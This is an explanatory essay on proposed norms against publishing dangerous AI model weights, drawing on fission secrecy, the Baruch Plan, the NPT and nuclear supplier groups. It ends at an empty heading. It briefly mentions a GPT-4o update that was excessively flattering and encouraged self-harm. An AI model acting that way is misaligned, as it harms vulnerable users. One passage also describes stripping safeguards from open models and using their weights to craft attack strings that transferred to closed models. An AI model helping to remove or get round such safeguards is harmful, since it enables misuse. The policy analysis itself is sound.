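# Norms against the open release of dangerous AI models

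## What open release means and how norms form

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model through a website or a programming interface. Others publish them, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. Publication has given powerful tools to researchers, small companies and countries with little AI industry of their own, but also to people whom no developer would knowingly serve. A developer cannot take a published model back. Researchers and officials have therefore asked whether developers and governments could adopt a shared norm against publishing the most dangerous models. The question had already come up in 2019, when OpenAI held back its model GPT-2 over it, and the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the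 Chinese company Moonshot AI, has since drawn the American government into the debate.

### Weights and the forms of release

Training adjusts a model's weights, example by example, until the model turns an input such as a question into a useful output. Running the trained model also requires its architecture (the code that defines how its parts connect) and a program that uses both. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that outsiders can easily write that program, so whoever holds the weights and the architecture in effect holds the model. Copying a model costs far less than training it. By their account, the computing to train a leading model in 2023 cost between $10 million and $100 million, while the weights usually fitted in a file of less than 256 gigabytes.

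People often call published models "open source", usually wrongly. Since 1998, open-source software has been formally defined as software whose licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the code for any purpose. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach conditions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, uses the narrower term "open-weight" for any model whose parameters the public can download. The licence matters little to how dangerous a release is. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's models, which Meta's licence expressly forbade.

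Between full secrecy and unrestricted release lie several intermediate arrangements. The examples here come from Seger and colleagues.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully private | No use of the model | Everything | DeepMind's Chinchilla |
| Structured access | Use of the model through the developer's service, under conditions | The weights, the filters and the power to cut a user off | OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 |
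| Gated download | The weights, for approved applicants | The choice of who gets the first copies | Meta's first LLaMA |
| Unrestricted release | The weights, for anyone | Often the training data and code | Meta's Llama 2 |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | Nothing | GPT-J |

Gated download has a poor record. The LLaMA weights leaked publicly about a week after Meta began giving them to selected researchers. In a staged release, the developer moves through these forms over time, starting with a few users or a smaller version, monitoring the results, and widening access if nothing alarming turns up.

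Structured access can be fine-grained. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks any access decision into three choices: which aspect of the model to share, what people may do with it, and which people get access. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) gives an example in which a government safety institute gets the weights, trusted researchers may fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) through the developer's servers, and the public gets a chat window.

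### Why publication differs from other releases

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to illustrate why an open release is irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it served from its own machines. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. If they had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published later that year, the company could have issued a better version but could not have withdrawn the copies already downloaded. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month. Sometimes there is no host that a government could order to take the file down. For example, the French company Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent,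 a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

Publishing a model's weights also means the developer can no longer see what people do with the model. A company that serves a model itself can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse, read the data they submit for fine-tuning and close their accounts. Once the weights are published, people can run and fine-tune the model on computers the developer doesn't control. The largest models still tend to run in commercial data centres, which legal measures can target, according to a 2024 report on published weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. Tse and colleagues likewise expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because serving and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and skill.

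Many of a model's safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Seger and colleagues note that with the image generator Stable Diffusion, this meant deleting one line of code. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse, and fine-tuning removes those. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that someone has retrained specifically to disable safeguards. They hold that enough retraining on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make the job onerous. Users can also get past the safeguards of closed models with clever prompts, so the difference between open and closed models is one of degree. But published weights can make closed models easier to attack too. Researchers used the weights of two open models to compute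 strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and the strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Copies of a model cross borders freely, so, as Kembery and colleagues observe, a poor decision anywhere creates risks everywhere. This limits what a norm can achieve. If nine developers hold back and a tenth publishes a comparable model, the nine have done little more than delay the risk. The length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert assessment for governments, put the lag at under a year. The gap was smaller still on some dangerous skills. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports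 that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of hands-on biological knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well.

Open release can still be justified. Some research into how models work needs the weights themselves. Hospitals can run an open-weight model without sending patients' data to anyone, and speakers of small languages can adapt one that its developer never meant for them. So most writers on the subject ask about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools and models. This test is sensible, but a developer can always point to a published model that is nearly as dangerous, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one. NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that are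 already out, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

### What counts as a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, give the usual definition of a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given ...". People who hold a norm think that others ought to follow it, and they disapprove of those who do not. Actors who break a norm they recognise tend to explain themselves, which gives observers a way to detect it. When the United States kept using landmines in South Korea in the 1990s, it gave reasons why it had to, which Finnemore and Sikkink take as evidence that it recognised an emerging norm against the weapon. For AI, the norm would be roughly that responsible developers do not publish the weights of models that could do grave harm.

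States can pass laws that nobody feels bound by, and a norm can hold without a law behind it, though campaigners usually want a treaty or statute eventually because the text settles what counts as a violation. A norm also differs from a company's policy, which binds only that company, and only for as long as its managers keep it. Kembery and Reed quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that if a model changed so much that open-sourcing it was no longer responsible, "then we won't". He was using the language of norms, but Kembery and Reed add that Meta had not said how it would decide. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues could still write that one company might freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to release.

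Restraint that suits the actor is hard to distinguish from adherence to a norm. A company that sells access to its model has a commercial reason to keep the weights private, and Seger and colleagues report that the laboratories that restricted access did so out of competitive concerns as well as worries about misuse. One cannot infer a norm from their secrecy alone. Better evidence comes from cases where an actor held back against its own interests, or where others in the field objected to a release.

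### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink worked mainly from two histories, votes for women and the laws of war, and found a similar course in both.

Norms start with people who want them, whom the two scholars call norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards campaigned for armies to treat the wounded and their medics as neutral. His campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. Norm entrepreneurs work by persuasion, and much of that involves describing an accepted practice so that it looks wrong. Dunant's circle, for example, had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medics as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to speak from, either a new one or an existing body such as the United Nations, and they usually need states to take up the cause. Some bypass states, as environmental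 campaigners did when they went directly to McDonald's over its clamshell sandwich boxes. That route matters for AI because companies make most of the decisions about release.

A norm reaches a tipping point when enough states adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have done so. By 1930, twenty states, about a third of those then existing, had given women the vote. Sixty states backed a ban on landmines by May 1997, and 124 backed the Ottawa treaty by the end of that year. It also matters which states adopt the norm. Some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without their support. For landmines, these were countries that made or used them, such as France and Britain. But not every critical state has to agree. The United States stayed out of the landmine treaty, and the norm still spread.

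AI probably would not allow the same latitude, because one published model is available everywhere, while a landmine ban saves lives in every country that keeps it, whatever the others do. Getting a third of states to join would also matter little, since most have no developer able to build a dangerous model and could join without giving anything up or changing the outcome. The critical states are the few with such developers, above all the United States and China.

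After the tipping point, a norm enters what Finnemore and Sikkink call a cascade. States now adopt it with little pressure at home, because other governments praise those that join and censure those that don't, sometimes adding rewards or sanctions, and because leaders want their country to be legitimate, accepted and esteemed. Adoption can speed up sharply. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its first twenty states, but only about twenty more years to reach another forty-eight. In the final stage, internalisation, people follow the norm without thinking about it. For example, hardly anybody now debates whether medics should have immunity in war. Much internalisation happens through professions, because training passes on values along with technique.

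Finnemore and Sikkink offered the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis, and they had no theory of why tipping happens. Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance campaign failed, although many of the people who ran it also ran the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. Features that seem to help a norm succeed include a clear and specific rule, a likeness to a norm people already accept, and a short causal chain from the practice to bodily harm for innocent people. A norm on releasing model weights could draw on the existing revulsion at biological weapons, but the causal chain from a download to an attack by a stranger is long.

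### The norm already in place

A new norm always meets older ones. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, argued that scholars had studied the campaigners and neglected their opponents, and so had mostly collected cases in which the campaigners won. He named the opponents norm antipreneurs: actors who defend an entrenched norm against challengers. (Between the two he placed milder roles, such as the rival campaigner who also wants change but of a different kind.)

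Defending an existing norm is easier than replacing it, because a campaigner must show both that present practice does harm and that the new rule would work, while a defender needs to win only one of those arguments. Defenders can call the warnings alarmist, which tends to succeed as long as nothing has gone catastrophically wrong. If that fails, they can criticize the untried replacement. Where institutions protect the old norm, defenders can also use votes, vetoes and delay. In the International Whaling Commission, for example, changing the catch quotas takes three quarters of the votes. Opponents of whaling reached that majority by recruiting new members, which raised the membership from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, and the commission then set the commercial quota at zero. The same voting rule now protects the ban. By 2015, with 89 members about evenly split, Japan would have needed some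 45 more on its side to lift it.

Openness is the older norm in AI. Programmers have shared source code for decades, academics routinely publish their work, and Seger and colleagues write that many AI researchers hold open-sourcing as a deep professional and personal value. When large laboratories began to restrict access, others objected that this would stifle innovation, shut out independent scrutiny and leave a handful of companies in control. The record also supported the defenders of openness. In 2024, eighteen experts convened by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said they lacked compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the experts' common ground, also concedes that some models, particularly future ones, could warrant "precautionary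 friction" such as staged release or structured access.

Bloomfield recounts how opponents in the developing world helped to defeat a campaign for global labour standards by calling it a new form of protectionism. Opponents of a norm against open release could easily make the same charge, since Tse and colleagues list the spread of AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories among the benefits of open weights.

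Still, openness in AI is less well protected than whaling was. It rests on habit and conviction, with no treaty or voting rule behind it. It was also never universal; the Carnegie group thought open, closed and mixed strategies were all acceptable for the technology of the day. The field already accepts that developers may keep their weights private, but campaigners still have to establish that this should be required for some models.

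### Four forms of the norm and five questions

What exactly the developer must do is unsettled. The proposals take four forms, and a developer could observe several at once.

The strictest norm is never to publish a model above a capability threshold, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon. Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. They want evaluations to trigger caution sooner for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot add controls after release. Seger and colleagues also expect some models to be too risky to publish, but qualify this with "at least initially".

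A testing norm would allow developers to release a model after measuring its dangerous abilities and finding them tolerable. For open-weight models, testing only the unmodified version is not enough. Casper and colleagues want evaluators to first tamper with the model as an attacker would.

Under a norm of delay, the developer would offer the model through its own service for a time before publishing the weights. Unexpected uses could then emerge while the developer could still change its plans, and society would have longer to prepare defences.

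The remaining form is to publish only with durable safeguards, which survive retraining. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or train the model in ways that make harmful retraining take a lot of work. Filtering has markedly reduced what some models know about dangerous biology, but one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update called such techniques immature.

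Scientists and governments have tried similar restraint before, with nuclear fission, dangerous pathogens and encryption. Five questions can be used to compare those attempts with the current ones in AI.

1. Who asked for restraint? A request from respected colleagues carries further than one from a rival who stands to gain by it.
2. Where did the line lie? If Finnemore and Sikkink are right that clear and specific norms do better, a line that only specialists can locate is a handicap.
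3. Could others see a breach? Everyone can see that a developer has published weights. Whether the model was over the threshold, or whether the developer tested it properly, is much less visible.
4. What did a breach cost? The price might be a loss of reputation among colleagues, a loss of customers or supplies, or a legal penalty.
5. What did those who held back receive? Esteem may be enough for a scientist. A company that gives up users, or a state that gives up influence, may want something more solid in return.

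## The attempt to stop publication on nuclear fission

The closest precedent for withholding a model's weights is a campaign by a few physicists in 1939 and 1940 to keep research on nuclear fission out of the journals. In fission, a heavy nucleus, such as uranium's, splits when a neutron strikes it. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, they set off a chain reaction, which can drive a power station or a bomb. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. The next question was whether it released neutrons, and how many.

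### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists found secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also distrusted him for taking out patents, although he had done so to control how others used the work. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York without a job, approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for it.

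On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, France's foremost nuclear physicist, that some physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold papers back, that they had reached no conclusion, and that he would cable if they did. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons, but in the surviving letter he asked for much less. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

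The Columbia group had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American journal, on 16 March, a day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. When news of the French paper arrived, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depends.

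On 31 March their colleague Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a definite plan. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, so that the date of receipt would establish who had been first. The journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The plan addressed the main disadvantage of secrecy for a scientist, which is losing credit.

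Most of the key people agreed. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support. Niels Bohr agreed too, though he doubted that fission could make a bomb or that physicists could keep the secret. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had also detected neutrons, promised to withhold future papers. John Tate, who handled nearly every important American physics paper as editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined.

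### Why Paris refused

Joliot and his two collaborators replied around 5 April that the plan was very reasonable but came too late, because in February a news agency had told the American press about the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that the Washington neutrons were a harmless side effect, emitted some seconds after fission, and asked them again to agree to the plan. Joliot cabled back that he favoured publishing now.

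Accounts of Joliot's reasons for refusing differ. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the American government's official history of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a single letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Joliot wrote to Szilard on 19 April that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the question. He added that newspapers and journals were already explaining how much energy fission could release, and that he had no other reasons.

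His team later remembered several more reasons, which Weart collected. Joliot believed in the open fellowship of scientists. The team could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought much nearer than a bomb. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. These recollections are probably closer to the whole truth than the letter, since Joliot had little reason to mention funding when turning down a request made for the sake of safety. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

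Joliot's refusal was enough to end the attempt because the Americans had agreed to hold back only if everyone else did. Eugene Wigner, another of Szilard's allies, had already warned a British colleague that American scientists might lose out if they kept silent while others published. Szilard argued instead that if the Americans held firm, they would see Joliot's results while Joliot could not see theirs, and he would have to join them. But George Pegram, the senior physicist whom Columbia had asked to decide, judged secrecy hopeless, and the Columbia papers went to print.

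On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote separately to the education ministry and the war office. Weart considers that the plan to stop publication had come "within an inch of success". Success might not have gained much time, because Georgy Flyorov and a colleague in Leningrad measured the neutrons from fission only days after the French.

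### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee to take charge of secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who would give up the chance to build a reputation. The only response he got, in April 1940, was an admiral's remark that the scientists might censor themselves.

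A few physicists had already started withholding results. Szilard had asked the *Physical Review* to hold his long paper on how to build a reactor. The most valuable result withheld was a measurement by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made carbon suitable as a moderator, the material a reactor needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but he did so when Pegram asked him to. Later in 1940 German physicists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Withholding a single number was therefore still useful more than a year after the general idea had become public.

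In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that common uranium, struck by neutrons, would turn by steps into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay the paper. On 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reporting element 93, now called neptunium, the first step on Turner's route. McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested against the publication, whereas a year earlier people at Columbia had objected to secrecy as a breach of scientific custom.

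At a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences' research council (in April, according to Smyth), Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had recently joined the academy, proposed a committee to control publication. The council set one up for all fields of military interest and put Breit in charge of a subcommittee on uranium. In an interview recorded by Weart (1975), *Gregory Breit*, Breit recalled describing the subcommittee's subject as isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He also left Szilard out of the group he consulted, because some people were prejudiced against Szilard.

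An editor who was unsure about a paper sent a copy to Breit, who sent it to the subcommittee's members and told the editor what they thought. They let harmless papers through and passed sensitive ones only to a small number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld work eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, although it had no legal power and the United States would not enter the war for more than a year. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier, but that they were now "essentially on a war basis".

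Breit had several advantages over Szilard. France was falling, he worked from within the Academy, and he did not need to win over Joliot because the French had already stopped publishing. Scientists whose papers were withheld also received credit later. In 1946 Tate prepared 18 withheld letters and articles for print, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). They included two reports from early 1941 on the discovery of plutonium, for which McMillan and Glenn Seaborg shared a Nobel Prize in 1951.

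### What the silence gave away

Flyorov, by then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one. The clue was easy to find. TIME reported during the war that the Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

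The evidence that Flyorov's letter started the Soviet bomb project is weaker than popular accounts often suggest. According to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books of the historian David Holloway's book on the project, it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, because Soviet spies had also obtained a British report explaining that a bomb was feasible. In *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway told Cindy Kelly that this report reached Moscow in October 1941 and that officials did nothing with it at first. The German army was approaching the city, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942 and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

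Holloway's interview also gives a good example of the harm publishing can do. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist working in Britain, wondered whether to publish a method for calculating critical mass, the amount of material a chain reaction needs, and decided to do so. Two of Flyorov's Soviet colleagues used it to estimate that a bomb would take about 10 kilograms. They learned more from Peierls's paper than Flyorov could from the journals' silence, which revealed only that a project existed.

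An AI developer that announces it is withholding a model because of its capabilities likewise tells rivals that those capabilities are achievable. Some rivals may try harder as a result, but they still have to build the model themselves.

### From voluntary restraint to law

Before printing the withheld papers, Tate asked for advice from Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee. Tolman replied in April 1946 that a prudent man would consult someone, given the Espionage Act, but that neither an author nor an editor was legally obliged to, which remained true for only a few more months.

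Many of the scientists wanted less secrecy. Those who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could discover the same facts of nature (*A tale of openness and secrecy*, Physics Today, 2012). A group at the University of Pennsylvania came close to proving this when they used Smyth's published report to work out further details of how the bomb functioned. They compiled the details into a book, and the War Department objected to it.

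Congress nevertheless chose secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which created a category called restricted data. It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission released it. Lawyers describe restricted data as "born secret" because the definition applies no matter who produced the information or how. Breit's committee had considered papers one at a time, with their authors' consent, whereas the Act made secrecy the default and disclosure punishable by prison or, in the gravest cases, death. But Manley (1950), a Los Alamos physicist who helped run declassification, quoted a committee that did not believe concealing scientific information could serve national security in the long term.

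In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had worked out the design from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government sued, arguing that the law covered the design even if Morland had derived it himself from public sources. In March a federal judge in Wisconsin barred publication while the case continued. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine ran the article in November.

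No higher court has decided whether the American government may suppress knowledge that a citizen has worked out independently. The injunction achieved little because it bound only one magazine, and somebody else had reached similar conclusions.

### Papers and weights

A physics paper conveys an idea, but its readers must still build something from it. After 1945 the Soviet Union knew the physics and had detailed descriptions of the American bomb from its spies, yet it still needed four years and an enormous workforce to build its own. By Holloway's figures, the project involved more than 600,000 people in 1951, many of them mining or searching for uranium. According to CERN Courier, scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project had warned that the ideas would not stay secret and that many countries could build bombs if they could get fissionable material. Access to uranium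 and plutonium could still be controlled after secrecy failed, and the later nuclear treaties made use of this.

Published model weights are much closer to a finished product than a paper on fission was, since anyone who downloads them can use the model at once. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon with a model's help would still need materials and laboratory skill, but would not have to repeat the developer's years of work. One breach of a norm against releasing weights could therefore do more damage than one indiscreet paper on fission.

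On the other hand, model weights are harder to reproduce independently than the fission results were. Groups in New York and Paris detected fission neutrons within weeks of each other, using equipment that a good university laboratory could assemble. Far fewer groups can afford to train a leading AI model, so withholding one can delay others, though lately by less than a year. Developers can also identify what to withhold more easily than the physicists could. Turner and McMillan thought their papers looked harmless, but a developer always knows which file contains its weights, though it may not know how dangerous they are.

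A company whose business or reputation depends on open release also loses much more by withholding a model than a physicist did by withholding a paper. The physicist mainly risked losing credit, which a journal could protect by recording the date it received the paper. Nobody can compensate the company as easily. There is also no one who can hold up model releases the way Tate could hold up almost any important American physics paper, because a developer can put its weights online without an editor's approval.

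## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the nuclear supplier groups

Secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union for long. Controls on bomb materials have worked much better, but governments took more than twenty years to agree on them, and their first attempt failed.

### The Baruch Plan

Early in 1946 the State Department asked a small panel of advisers, with Robert Oppenheimer as its physicist, how the world might control atomic energy. The panel proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, would have had a worldwide monopoly over most of the field, including the plants, materials and processes needed for a bomb. This would have made breaches easier to recognise, because only the authority could lawfully have mined or enriched uranium, and any government caught doing so would have been in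 breach, whatever reason it gave.

The panel left out penalties to avoid suggesting that it distrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, added them. He wanted "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch announced the plan on 14 June. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and then consider how to enforce the ban. He also refused to give up the veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals stalled there because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council.

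The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without the quarrel over the veto. Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb was already under way, and the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying, forty years later, that Stalin would not have given it up. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Americans were rapidly demobilising their army and would not give up their bombs until controls were in place, so each government wanted the other to make concessions first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", because the two powers had conflicting interests around the world and their mistrust had been growing since early 1945.

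The plan would also have required the Soviet Union to stop developing nuclear weapons while it was behind the United States. By 1968 both powers had large arsenals, and the treaty they sponsored that year restricted other countries more than it restricted them.

### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons divides its members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states. The main promises, from the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, are these:

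| Article | Who makes the promise | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | To give nuclear weapons to nobody, and not to help any other state make them |
| II | All other members | Not to receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members | To accept inspection of all their nuclear material |
| III | Every member | To export nuclear material, and equipment specially designed for it, to non-nuclear-weapon states only under inspection |
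| IV | Every member | To respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy and share the technology for it |
| VI | Every member | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |

The disarmament think tank BASIC describes a bargain in which most countries permanently renounced nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. The promise to disarm is less precise than the promise to renounce nuclear weapons. Inspectors can check whether Japan has diverted plutonium, but Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, and NTI's *Understanding the text of the treaty* calls the obligation vague and undefined.

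Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. It now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

The 1967 date looks arbitrary, and India has long called the division unfair. But the date has been easy to apply, since governments can hardly dispute whether a country had exploded a bomb by then. A capability threshold for AI models would be much easier to dispute.

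### Counting fissile material

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a fast chain reaction, and bomb designers want about 90 per cent. Raising the proportion takes a plant with thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium has to be made in a reactor, and a reprocessing plant must then separate it chemically from the highly radioactive spent fuel. Few companies can make the equipment for either route. Amateurs worked out much of the hydrogen bomb's design in the 1970s, but they could not have made the plutonium or enriched uranium it needs.

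The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that carries out the inspections, audits nuclear material much as an accountant audits cash. The operator of a plant records everything that enters and leaves, and periodically measures what is there. Inspectors then calculate the "material unaccounted for":

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no theft or loss, the gap between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material would be zero. Real measurements have errors, so inspectors ask whether the gap is larger than those errors could explain. They check the operator's figures by weighing containers, taking samples and measuring radiation, and they leave seals and cameras in place between visits. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms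 of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

The method works well where material comes in countable items such as fuel rods, and less well where it is liquid or powder. If a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within one per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants have to rely heavily on the cameras and seals.

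An audit covers only the material a government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take environmental samples.

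### The supplier groups

Article III requires inspection of exported equipment that is "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear material, but does not list that equipment. In 1971 a group of exporting countries began to meet under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to write a list. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, published it in 1974. It is called a trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers the inspection requirement.

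In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States, both intended for peaceful use. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it. The test showed how much a country could do with civilian imports, and the Zangger Committee could not fully control such exports because France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty either.

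Seven suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, therefore started meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its own guidelines and trigger list in 1978 and urged particular restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group added a second list for dual-use goods, such as precision machine tools, which also have ordinary industrial uses. It also agreed to supply trigger-list items only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under inspection. Each member applies the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export law.

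*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) argues that without a cartel of nuclear suppliers, more suppliers enter the market and compete harder, and a buyer refused by one supplier, or offered strict conditions, can go to another.

In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rule on full inspection. India had nuclear weapons and still refused to join the treaty. In return, it separated its civilian plants from its military ones, opened the civilian ones to inspection and repeated its promise not to test. Supporters could point to the extra reactors under inspection. Critics objected that India was getting the nuclear trade that other countries had obtained by renouncing nuclear weapons. The critics had the better argument about the norm, since the exemption showed that a sufficiently important country could refuse to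 join the treaty and still be rewarded. China later sold more reactors to Pakistan, which had also refused to join.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

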